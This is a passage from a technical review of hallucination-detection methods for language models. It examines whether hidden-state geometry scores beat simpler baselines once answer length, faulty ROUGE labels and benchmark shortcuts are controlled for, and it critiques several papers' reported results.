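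Unassociated errors made up 84% of the Llama model's wrong answers. But on questions about the people with the most page views, associated errors were nearly 30% of all errors. Users presumably ask more often about well-known people, so associated errors may be more common in practice than in the overall results.

### Falsity, uncertainty or odd text

Experiments suggest that geometric scores don't track falsity. The hidden score flagged a reply that was true but irrelevant, and hidden states for associated errors, such as a false claim about Obama's birthplace, overlapped with those for correct answers. Researchers tested the associated errors with a probe rather than the hidden score, so nobody has shown both failures with the same detector. Raimondi and colleagues build a similar limit into the D-Score, which they expect to respond only to unsupported claims to which the model assigns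 low probability.

Uncertainty and oddness are the more plausible candidates, and which matters more seems to depend on the score. EigenScore compares several answers to one question, so it measures the model's uncertainty fairly directly, though differences in phrasing also affect it. The hidden score and matrix entropy each describe a single text. In the template experiments, they responded strongly to missing words, repeated sentences and changes of topic, all of which make a text odd. They also responded to wrong numbers, but a wrong number can itself be odd if the model predicted the right one.

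*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers more direct evidence of uncertainty. It measures how far a last-layer hidden state is from a decision boundary, where two tokens would receive equal scores. Hidden states were closer to these boundaries for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, so a smaller change would have made the model choose a different token.

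Distance from a boundary can show that a choice was close, but not which option is true. The two sotorasib answers differ in whether the model writes C or D. The hidden state just before that letter is the same for both, so a detector that used that state would flag both answers or neither.

A model's uncertainty also doesn't show that it lacks the answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions that eight models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters got wrong. They converted hidden states from the middle layers into token scores, as a model normally does only after the last layer. In 23% to 42% of the failures, the first token of the right answer scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. A separate trained probe found the right answer in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a control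 trained on random labels. So in a sizeable minority of failures, the hidden states contained evidence for the right answer, but the model produced a different token.

That evidence might in principle let a detector tell a false answer from a merely uncertain one, but so far hidden states seem to add only a little to what the output already reveals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the question, the answer's text, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers into one detector. Adding a hidden-state probe raised AUROC by about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, because for one of the two models the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The second gain is statistically clear, so the hidden states contained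 some information about errors that the output lacked.

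## How much of the signal is answer length or faulty labelling?

An AUROC depends on the labels as well as on the detector. Most studies of hidden-state geometry test thousands of answers, too many for people to check, so a program or another model labels them as right or wrong. If that grader tends to mark long answers wrong, any score that rises with length will look like a good error detector, even if it is unrelated to whether the answers are true.

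### Grading by word overlap

A common automatic grader is ROUGE-L, which Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both used. It finds the longest run of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that run as a share of the answer, recall is its length as a share of the reference, and the grade is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

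Researchers usually count an answer as right if F1 reaches a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example of how scoring by word overlap can mislabel a correct answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replies "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference is just "1813". Only one of the answer's twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, which fails a threshold of 0.3. At that threshold, every answer of six or more words fails against a one-word reference. Wrong answers can also pass, as when "23 episodes" gets an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

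To measure how often ROUGE misjudges answers, Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to Google-search questions. They chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE and a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdict was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. These figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

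The published precision and recall fit a sample with 70 wrong answers, of which each grader caught 67. The judge also marked 24 right answers wrong, while ROUGE marked 100 right answers wrong, so ROUGE's precision was only 0.401. The sample overrepresents disputed answers and therefore exaggerates ROUGE's error rate on ordinary ones, but the problem remains on the full question sets. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the Google-search questions correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct.

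### The same detectors with better labels

Janiak and colleagues then scored several detectors on the same answers, once with ROUGE labels and once with the judge's. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three question sets that the models had to answer from memory. The hidden score is the single-answer measure from LLM-Check.

| Score | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
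|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| Hidden score | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length of the answer | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length was the best detector for both models. With the judge's labels, EigenScore and effective rank fell for both models, by up to 0.16. Semantic entropy fell by 0.07 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama. Perplexity fell as much as EigenScore for Mistral, so faulty labels can inflate the measured performance of non-geometric scores as well as geometric ones.

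The paper's most prominent number is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, for perplexity with Mistral on Google-search questions. The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31%. The larger percentage comes from dividing the difference by 0.584 instead of 0.852.

The gap narrows when the prompt includes five worked examples, which encourage answers in the same short form as the references. EigenScore then fell from 0.760 to 0.694 for Mistral and hardly changed for Llama. ROUGE labels in older papers are therefore less of a concern if the models gave very short answers.

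Faulty labels may also explain why EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA rose when Chen and colleagues made their overlap test stricter. A stricter test marks more long but correct answers as wrong, and these mistakes raise the AUROC of a score that increases with length.

The judge's labels are also flawed for studying confabulation, because Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 Google-search questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. In both sets, refusals make up about 27% of the answers labelled as errors. A refusal contains no invented answer, and a detector could get credit for flagging one just by recognising stock phrases. But refusals can't explain Mistral's large drops in the table above, because without worked examples they made up less than 4% of its errors on every question set.

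### When labels and scores share a bias

Labelling errors can pull detectors' measured AUROCs towards 0.5 without changing which detector scores higher. Suppose the errors are random, with a tenth of the answers labelled wrong really being right and a tenth of those labelled right really being wrong. A detector with a true AUROC of A then has a measured AUROC of 0.8A + 0.1, so a true 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true 0.70 becomes 0.66.

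Labelling mistakes can change the ranking if they are related to the score. Suppose that four right answers have 2, 3, 12 and 14 words, and two wrong ones have 4 and 11. Each wrong answer is longer than two of the four right ones, so length has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. If a grader then marks the 12-word and 14-word answers wrong for being too long, every answer labelled wrong is longer than every answer labelled right, and the AUROC of length rises to 1.

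In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that random label errors add noise to an AUROC without favouring any method, whereas a bias shared by the labels and the scores distorts comparisons between methods. They show that answer length is one such bias in practice, using eight detection methods, seven graders, four models and four question sets.

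Some of the detectors depend directly on answer length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 30-token answer 0.04. Santilli and colleagues found that simply counting tokens or characters was competitive with the detection methods when answers were graded by word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when language models did the grading.

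They also had four people rate each of 450 answers, and the model-based graders agreed with people best. But a model-based grader can also share biases with a detector, and Santilli and colleagues warn that scores may be inflated if the same model both grades the answers and forms part of the detection method. Farquhar and colleagues used one model to group answers and a different model from the same company to grade them. The two models might still make some of the same mistakes, but nothing suggests that this explains much of semantic entropy's success.

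### Length as a detector

Answer length is still useful with better grading. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers still tended to be longer when the judge supplied the labels. They tested three detectors that use only length: the length of one answer, the average length of the ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths.

The table sets these beside the usual scores. The AUROCs use the judge's labels and prompts with five worked examples.

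| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | | | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | | | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of ten lengths | | | 0.751 | 0.610 |

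Effective rank needs only one answer, so it is fair to compare it with the length of one answer, and the two score practically the same. EigenScore uses ten answers. With Llama, it did better than their average length but slightly worse than the standard deviation of their lengths. With Mistral, it did worse than the average length. Semantic entropy did better than every length measure with both models, but only by about 0.02 in each case.

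This differs from the result of Santilli and colleagues, who found that length performed worst of the methods they tested once models graded the answers. The two studies used different question sets, models and competing methods, and the relation between length and error may depend on all of these. Length is evidently a strong baseline in some tests and a weak one in others, so each study has to report how well length predicts errors on its own data.

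Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthens the text without adding any claims. On Google-search questions, AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. They do not name the detector used in this test, but 0.852 matches the figure for perplexity with ROUGE labels. With those labels, an increase would be expected, because repetition makes a correct answer less likely to be labelled correct.

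### Scores that change with length by construction

A correlation with length could arise because long answers differ from short ones in content. For some scores, though, the formula itself guarantees a dependence on length. The attention score from LLM-Check averages the logarithms of the weights that tokens give to themselves. Suppose that attention is uniform, so each token divides its weight equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The first token then has a self-attention of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and token i has 1/i. The score is

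(1/n) × [ln 1 + ln(1/2) + ... + ln(1/n)]

The score is −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for a text of 100. Its magnitude more than doubles even though the attention pattern and the truth of the text haven't changed.

Effective rank depends on length by construction in a different way. It counts the directions that the token states fill, and n tokens can fill at most n directions, so a three-token answer can't score above 3. EigenScore doesn't have this limit because it compares the same number of sampled answers whatever their length. Its even stronger correlation with length must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that longer answers leave more room for variation in wording, which moves the hidden states of their last tokens apart.

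*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) describes three ways that text length affects a detector's scores. Scores based on hidden states change because the number of tokens affects how the formulas centre and scale the data. Scores based on attention change because a token's weights depend on its position, as in the example above. Scores based on output probabilities are less affected, since an average over tokens becomes more stable as the text grows. But the highest entropy among 100 tokens will usually exceed the highest among 10, so a detector that uses the maximum still tends to give longer texts higher scores.

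### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues remove the effect of length by comparing answers only with others of similar length:

1. Sort the answers by length and divide them into groups of equal size. Use the smallest number of groups for which score and length have almost no correlation within any group (below 0.1), while keeping at least 25 pairs of one wrong and one right answer in each.
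2. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction from each score.
3. Compute an AUROC within each group.
4. Average the AUROCs, weighting each group by its number of wrong answers times its number of right ones.

Suppose answers are sorted by length into three groups of 100. The short group has 10 wrong answers, the middle group 50 and the long group 90, which gives 900, 2,500 and 900 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. If the AUROCs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the length-controlled AUROC is (900 × 0.6 + 2,500 × 0.7 + 900 × 0.6)/4,300 = 0.66. The middle group counts most because it has the most pairs.

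A simpler way to control for length is to discard answers until the right and wrong ones match in length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this for four models and two question sets. Length alone then had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53 in all eight pairings.

Dahlem and colleagues applied their method to ready-made answers from HaluEval (a general benchmark), MedHallu (a medical one) and TruthfulQA. They ran the models over the supplied text, a procedure called teacher forcing. Length alone separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on HaluEval, with an AUROC of 0.96, but the AUROC was 0.74 on MedHallu and only 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Controlling for length lowered the AUROCs of other detectors by up to 0.28. The typical drop was about 0.09 for hidden-state scores and practically zero for output entropy.

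Their own scores measure the conductance of an attention map, treated as a network of tokens. For each way of splitting the tokens into two groups, the weight of the links between the groups is divided by the total weight of the links attached to the smaller group. Conductance is the lowest result. It is low when the network has a bottleneck and high when attention spreads widely.

Dahlem and colleagues report that these scores still have AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 after length control, so length does not explain all of the signal, but that range describes their better results. In their main comparison, which covers four small, older models including GPT-2, 30 of the 45 AUROCs for these scores are below 0.62. On newer models with up to 8 billion parameters, the main scores had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.79 on HaluEval and were weaker elsewhere.

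Two features of the method also favour high figures. Dahlem and colleagues used the labels to reverse any score that ranked answers in the wrong order, so no result can fall below 0.5. On HaluEval, where the results are best, hardly any short answers but nearly all long ones are hallucinated, so the adjusted figure depends mostly on medium-length answers, the only ones that include enough hallucinated and non-hallucinated examples.

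The direction of the signal also differs between benchmarks. On HaluEval, hallucinated answers tended to have low conductance, with 47.5% of them in the lowest third of all answers. On MedHallu they tended to have high conductance, with 45.1% in the highest third. A rule that flagged low conductance would therefore do well on HaluEval but worse than chance on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of failure, one where attention concentrates on too few tokens and one where it spreads over too many. But hallucinated answers are also longer than average on HaluEval and shorter than average on MedHallu, and these percentages do not appear to be adjusted for length, so length may explain some of the reversal.

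They also prove that a detector using only the singular values of an attention map, or the eigenvalues of a symmetric version of it, cannot distinguish the map from one in which every link is reversed. With two tokens, for example, a map in which the second attends only to the first has singular values of 1 and 0, and so does a map in which the first attends only to the second. These scores can measure how strongly tokens are connected but not the direction of the connection. In most text generators, however, the direction is already known because a token can attend only to earlier ones.

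### Does length control remove too much?

Longer answers may really contain more errors. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. *HalluCXR* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret chest X-rays, reports hallucinations in 35% of answers in the second-shortest fifth and 97% in the longest fifth. Predicting hallucination from length alone gave an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence and other features raised it only to 0.858.

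A person deciding which answers to check should therefore consider their length, and a detector that reflects length is useful to that extent. But anyone can count words without access to hidden states, so the part of a geometric score that comes from length is not evidence that the geometry reveals confabulation. The length-controlled figure is the right one for that question.

A score that correlates strongly with answer length may still measure something else. On Mistral, EigenScore's correlation with length is 0.89, which leaves about 20% of its variance unexplained, and that part might separate right answers from wrong ones. Janiak and colleagues did not compare answers of similar length, which would test this.

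Confidence can also correlate with answer length because wrong answers are both longer and less confident. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests this with a confidence measure taken from an answer's first token. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the measure's correlation with length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Adjusting for whether the answer was correct shrank the correlation to between −0.02 and −0.04, so most of it came from correctness. On TriviaQA, the adjustment removed less, and correlations of −0.17 and −0.18 remained for two of the models.

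Some detectors keep nearly all their accuracy when length is no longer informative. *U-Space* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning. Across four question sets, length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, which fell to 0.524 under length control. The AUROC of the paper's own detector, U-LENS, fell by only 0.018.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison, testing 46 scores on three models in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They examined length on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the errors in each model's own responses to supplied texts. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count was the best detector for this model, with an AUROC of 0.75, ahead of the attention score at 0.69. Within each fifth, token count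 was close to chance.

With Mistral-7B, two scores based on token probabilities, one of them the probability of the whole response, still worked in all five length groups, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75. On both Llama models, the same two scores were near or below chance. The attention score with Llama-2-13B ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the five groups and generally did better on longer responses. It therefore contains information beyond length for this model, although its correlation with the token count averaged 0.61 across all the tests. Agnimo and colleagues conclude that length alone does not explain the performance of every score. But the scores that worked most consistently across length groups use the model's output probabilities, not the shape of its hidden states.

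In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) got a steadier result from hidden states. They studied models that carry out requests by calling software tools, such as a flight-booking tool. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date and the model fills one in, the date counts as a hallucination. They trained a small add-on that modifies the model's hidden states and then names any detail the user did not supply.

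The add-on's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every length quartile of the tool calls. It fell to 0.865 in the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 calls, so the figure is uncertain. Its mistakes were also almost uncorrelated with the output features that Vijayvargiya and Lokesh examined.

This is good evidence that hidden states can carry a signal about unsupported content independently of answer length. It is weaker evidence about confabulation, because the models often filled in the missing details confidently, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.64. The add-on also learned from 16,000 labelled examples. A linear probe trained on the unmodified hidden states reached 0.78. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh did not test EigenScore, effective rank or any other fixed measure of shape.

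## Do geometric scores beat simpler detectors once test-set shortcuts are removed?

Wording, like length, can reveal an answer's label. If the right and wrong answers in a test set come from different writers, a detector may tell them apart by style alone. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tried to measure how much of the field's success depends on such shortcuts. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

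### Wrong answers made to order

HaluEval is one of the six datasets. To build its question-answering part, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 questions with known answers and told ChatGPT to write a plausible wrong answer to each. The instructions allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which may help explain why length was such a good detector on HaluEval. ChatGPT also wrote all of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so a detector could tell them apart by style.

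A trained classifier can exploit these differences. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to label answers from their text. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, but 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, the paper's new dataset. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ both contain errors that models made naturally.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe a more direct shortcut in four of their six datasets, where the prompt contains both a right answer and a wrong one. They attribute this format to HaluEval, although the original HaluEval test showed a model only one answer at a time.

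Their control for such shortcuts measures how similar the wrong answer is to the reference answer. It counts the words in each, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity of the weighted counts. Without the weights, "U.S. Highway 70" and "U.S. Highway 60" share two of their three words and have a similarity of 0.67. This control never uses the model under test, but its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

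The control needs the reference answer, so it is not a fair rival to a detector. The published formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, while an AUROC needs separate scores for right and wrong answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they got these. The fine-tuned classifier is better evidence of a shortcut, since it worked without a reference answer. So is their test of a trained probe, which scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when they repeated the test with freely generated ones.

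### What the detectors scored

That probe is DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduced. It works as follows:

1. Take the hidden states at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way up the model, and average each over the answer's tokens.
2. For each of the six pairs of layers, compute the difference between the two averages, the cosine of the angle between them and the distance between them.
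3. Feed all of these numbers (49,164 for Llama-3.3-70B) into a logistic regression trained on labelled answers.

They also reimplemented HaloScope, a method that learns from unlabelled answers. Their version finds the main directions in which a collection of hidden states varies, then measures a new hidden state's error, which is the length of the part that lies outside those directions. If the only main direction were the horizontal axis, a state at (3, 4) would have an error of 4.

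The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, the only model tested with every method. INSIDE is the paper's version of EigenScore, and SAPLMA is a linear probe here. Activation variance is a classifier trained on how much each number in the hidden state varies across ten sampled answers.

| Detector | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
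| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.69 | | 0.77 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most published detectors perform near chance once test-set shortcuts are removed, and that only trained probes on the upper layers work consistently. Across all 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

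DRIFT's success is little evidence that the shape of the path hidden states follow through the layers helps detect confabulation. A version that only concatenated the hidden states from different layers scored 0.911 on HaluBench, almost the same as DRIFT's 0.915. A linear classifier can compute differences between layers from the concatenated states, so DRIFT adds only six cosines and six distances, which evidently contributed almost nothing. HalluShift, which uses a single cosine between two layers, scored 0.31 on HaluBench, or only 0.69 with its ranking reversed.

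### The tested models did not write the answers

The papers that introduced HaluBench and RAGTruth show that the answers in both datasets came from sources other than the model being tested. Hussain and Kantarcioglu nevertheless treat the two as the clean tests, describing them as "live-generated" datasets in which the model responds freely.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, assembled HaluBench from about 15,000 ready-made answers. About 10,000 came from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and 4,000 from four question sets on finance, medicine and general reading. Half of those 4,000 were the original right answers, and the rest were right answers that GPT-4o had subtly altered to make them wrong. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 examples at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval, the dataset whose results they had dismissed.

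Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* describes the same problem. Nomic and HaluBench's makers mapped embeddings of the benchmark's answers without the questions or passages, and right and wrong answers still formed visibly separate clusters. They traced the pattern to the part of HaluBench taken from HaluEval.

The results for HaluBench are therefore teacher-forced, and style may account for much of the 0.91. The text-similarity control scored 0.77 there, although a diagram in *PARALLAX* shows it at about 0.50 on both supposedly clean datasets. DRIFT also needed only about 20 labelled examples to reach its full accuracy on HaluBench, as one would expect if the groups were easy to tell apart. Its scores varied little with model size (0.896 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 0.915 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama).

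*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has more realistic errors, drawn from nearly 18,000 natural responses by six models. But those models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama-2 models, none of which appears in *PARALLAX*, so Llama-3.3-70B was again processing other models' answers.

Testing a detector on text written by a different model matters most for sampling methods such as EigenScore. If Llama-3.3-70B gives ten consistent answers to a question, that is little evidence of whether GPT-4 made a mistake on it. Trained probes are less affected. Obeso and colleagues found that theirs lost little accuracy on text from another model.

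### Numbers that do not fit together

*PARALLAX* repeatedly states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its table lists 0.39 for a probe called PRISM and 0.78 for activation variance. With 153 answers in one class and 347 in the other, chance typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03, so sampling error can't explain the 0.78. If the figure is correct, activation variance, which is closely related to EigenScore, was the only good detector on the hardest dataset. That would contradict the paper's main conclusion.

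However, the activation variance results may be wrong. The method scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to models repeating popular myths confidently and therefore with little variance. That would explain a reversed ranking from a fixed formula, but a trained classifier should learn from its labels whether low variance indicates a true or a false answer.

One possible cause is the data split. TruthfulQA supplies a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the split was balanced by label without keeping each pair together. The two answers may have nearly the same variance but opposite labels. If so, a classifier trained on one would tend to mislabel the other.

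The result for INSIDE's EigenScore is also suspicious, because it is 0.50 on four of the six datasets. According to an appendix, all text was generated at a temperature of 0, at which a model gives the same answer every time. Ten identical answers would leave no disagreement for INSIDE or SelfCheckGPT to measure. But activation variance would then be zero for every question and could not have scored 0.78, so the appendix must be wrong about at least some of the methods. The 0.50 more likely reflects a failed reimplementation or an unsuitable test than a failure of the method, since EigenScore scored between 0.66 and 0.69 in the previous section, even with better labels.

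The trained probes' low scores on RAGTruth are also puzzling. Niu and colleagues found hallucinations in about 6% of the answers and summaries from the two OpenAI models and 41% of those from the other four models. A detector that only recognised OpenAI's writing would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.68. If the 500 examples have the same mix of writers as the full dataset, a probe trained on 400 examples might be expected to do at least that well, but DRIFT and SAPLMA scored slightly below chance.

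DRIFT's results vary from table to table. The last column below comes from the transfer experiments and shows DRIFT's scores when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Main results | Verification | Transfer experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The difference on HaluBench between the first two columns is only rounding, but the others are large, and the paper does not explain them.

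In the transfer experiments, the best score on a new dataset was 0.725, from a probe trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say this shows that probes transfer between datasets with the same format, though they classify these two as having different formats. The shared answers are a more likely explanation. Transfer failed between the two supposedly clean datasets. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, and one trained on HaluBench scored 0.522 on RAGTruth.

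*PARALLAX* therefore shows convincingly that testing detectors on ready-made answers is risky, but its rankings are not reliable enough to settle which detectors work. Its HaluEval test with freely generated answers comes closest to the conditions under which a model confabulates, but the paper reports only DRIFT's score on that test.

### What hidden states add to the output

Even with better data, comparing a detector's AUROC with that of a simple control would not show what the detector adds, because two detectors can both score 0.75 whether they catch the same errors or different ones. Using both would help if the second catches errors that the first misses. Otherwise, the second is redundant.

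Li, Ma and Wang tested this directly, using answers that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had written themselves. They trained a separate classifier on each of five sources of information:

- the identity of the answer, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question
- its surface form, such as its length
- its text
- the model's token probabilities and the agreement among six answers
- the question

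Another classifier combined the five scores. Adding a hidden-state probe's score to this baseline showed how much the probe raised the AUROC on questions outside the training set. Because the baseline already includes length, wording and the question, a probe that merely detected one of these should add little. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that clues in the question inflate many published results, but in the multiple-choice test the question alone gave an AUROC of only 0.58 with Qwen.

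In the other task, the models had to recall identifiers of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a nonexistent identifier, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness counted as right.

| Task and model | Combined baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
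| Invented identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The hidden state was a good detector of invented identifiers, but almost everything it detected was already visible in the output. It added more on multiple-choice questions, though part of that gain came from gaps in the baseline. Llama's answers usually included an explanation, but the baseline used only the text of the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full explanation, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. For Qwen, the baseline's probability and agreement signals alone scored 0.826, slightly better than the combined baseline. The hidden state's gain over those signals was 0.023.

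Removing the probability and agreement signals made the hidden state look far more useful. On multiple-choice questions, the gain from adding it rose to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama, although the combined detector became less accurate. A paper that compares hidden states only with the text of an answer could report a gain this large.

### Could a geometric score find something the probe missed?

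Li, Ma and Wang's results set a limit on some geometric scores, although they did not test any. A score computed from a hidden state can't contain more information than the hidden state. If an ideal classifier could extract nothing further from the hidden state, adding the state's length or any other number calculated from it would not help.

However, a linear probe can't separate two groups when one surrounds the other, like the shell and ball described earlier, so a geometric score might detect curved structure that the probe misses.

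Li, Ma and Wang tried two nonlinear classifiers on Qwen's hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, boosted decision trees gave a gain of 0.023 and a small neural network 0.005, both below the linear probe's 0.029. This is some evidence against a large nonlinear signal, but they had only 1,750 questions, and the neural network often reached its training limit before it finished learning. A fixed formula needs no training, so it might still detect a pattern that a classifier would need many more examples to learn.

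The limit also applies only to the recorded hidden states, which were one vector per answer from a layer 70% of the way up the model. For identifiers, that vector was an average over the identifier's tokens. The hidden score, EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension also use the states of other tokens or other answers, which the probe didn't have, so they might add more than the probe did. But the baseline already measured agreement among six answers, so EigenScore would have to improve on that.

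### Labels, samples and computing time

Detectors also differ in what the user has to supply, so a higher AUROC does not always make a detector better. The table lists typical requirements from the studies discussed so far.

| Detector | Labelled answers | Extra answers to each question | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | None | None | None |
| Token probability | None | None | Output probabilities |
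| Hidden score or effective rank | None | None | Hidden states |
| Local intrinsic dimension | None, except to choose a cut-off | None | Stored hidden states from hundreds of other answers |
| EigenScore | None | About 10 | Hidden states |
| Semantic entropy | None | About 10 | A model to judge entailment |
| TOHA | About 100 | None | Attention maps |
| Linear probe | 250 or more | None | Hidden states |
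| Prompted judge | None | None | One call to a capable model |

Geometric scores have no clear advantage over other detectors with the same requirements on questions answered from memory. In the re-test by Janiak and colleagues, effective rank only matched answer length, and EigenScore did worse than semantic entropy. TOHA beat a linear probe trained on equally few labels, but that test used questions that came with a passage.

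Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best accuracy on TruthfulQA with 250 labels. Once the hidden states were in memory, SAPLMA took 0.11 seconds per answer, HaloScope 0.39 and DRIFT 1.19. These times exclude running the model to get the hidden states, which adds little time if the model is writing the answer anyway.

Sampling takes much more compute. The paper puts SelfCheckGPT at about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model. That looks too high, because at that rate TruthfulQA alone would have taken 34 hours on the paper's eight GPUs, and the whole evaluation of a model that size took at most 24 hours.

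Hidden states may be more useful for avoiding repeated sampling than for improving accuracy. In Li, Ma and Wang's multiple-choice test with Qwen, a probe on one hidden state scored 0.829, slightly above the 0.820 of a baseline that needed six answers to every question. Both required labelled training data. A service that can't generate several answers per question might reasonably choose the probe, even if it would add little to a full set of output signals.

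Asking another model is a strong alternative when there is a passage to check against. Ravi and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B whether each HaluBench answer was faithful to its passage, and it was right 80.1% of the time without training for the task. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, DRIFT's AUROC of 0.915 corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%. So a probe trained on this dataset may be only slightly more accurate than a model that reads the passage.

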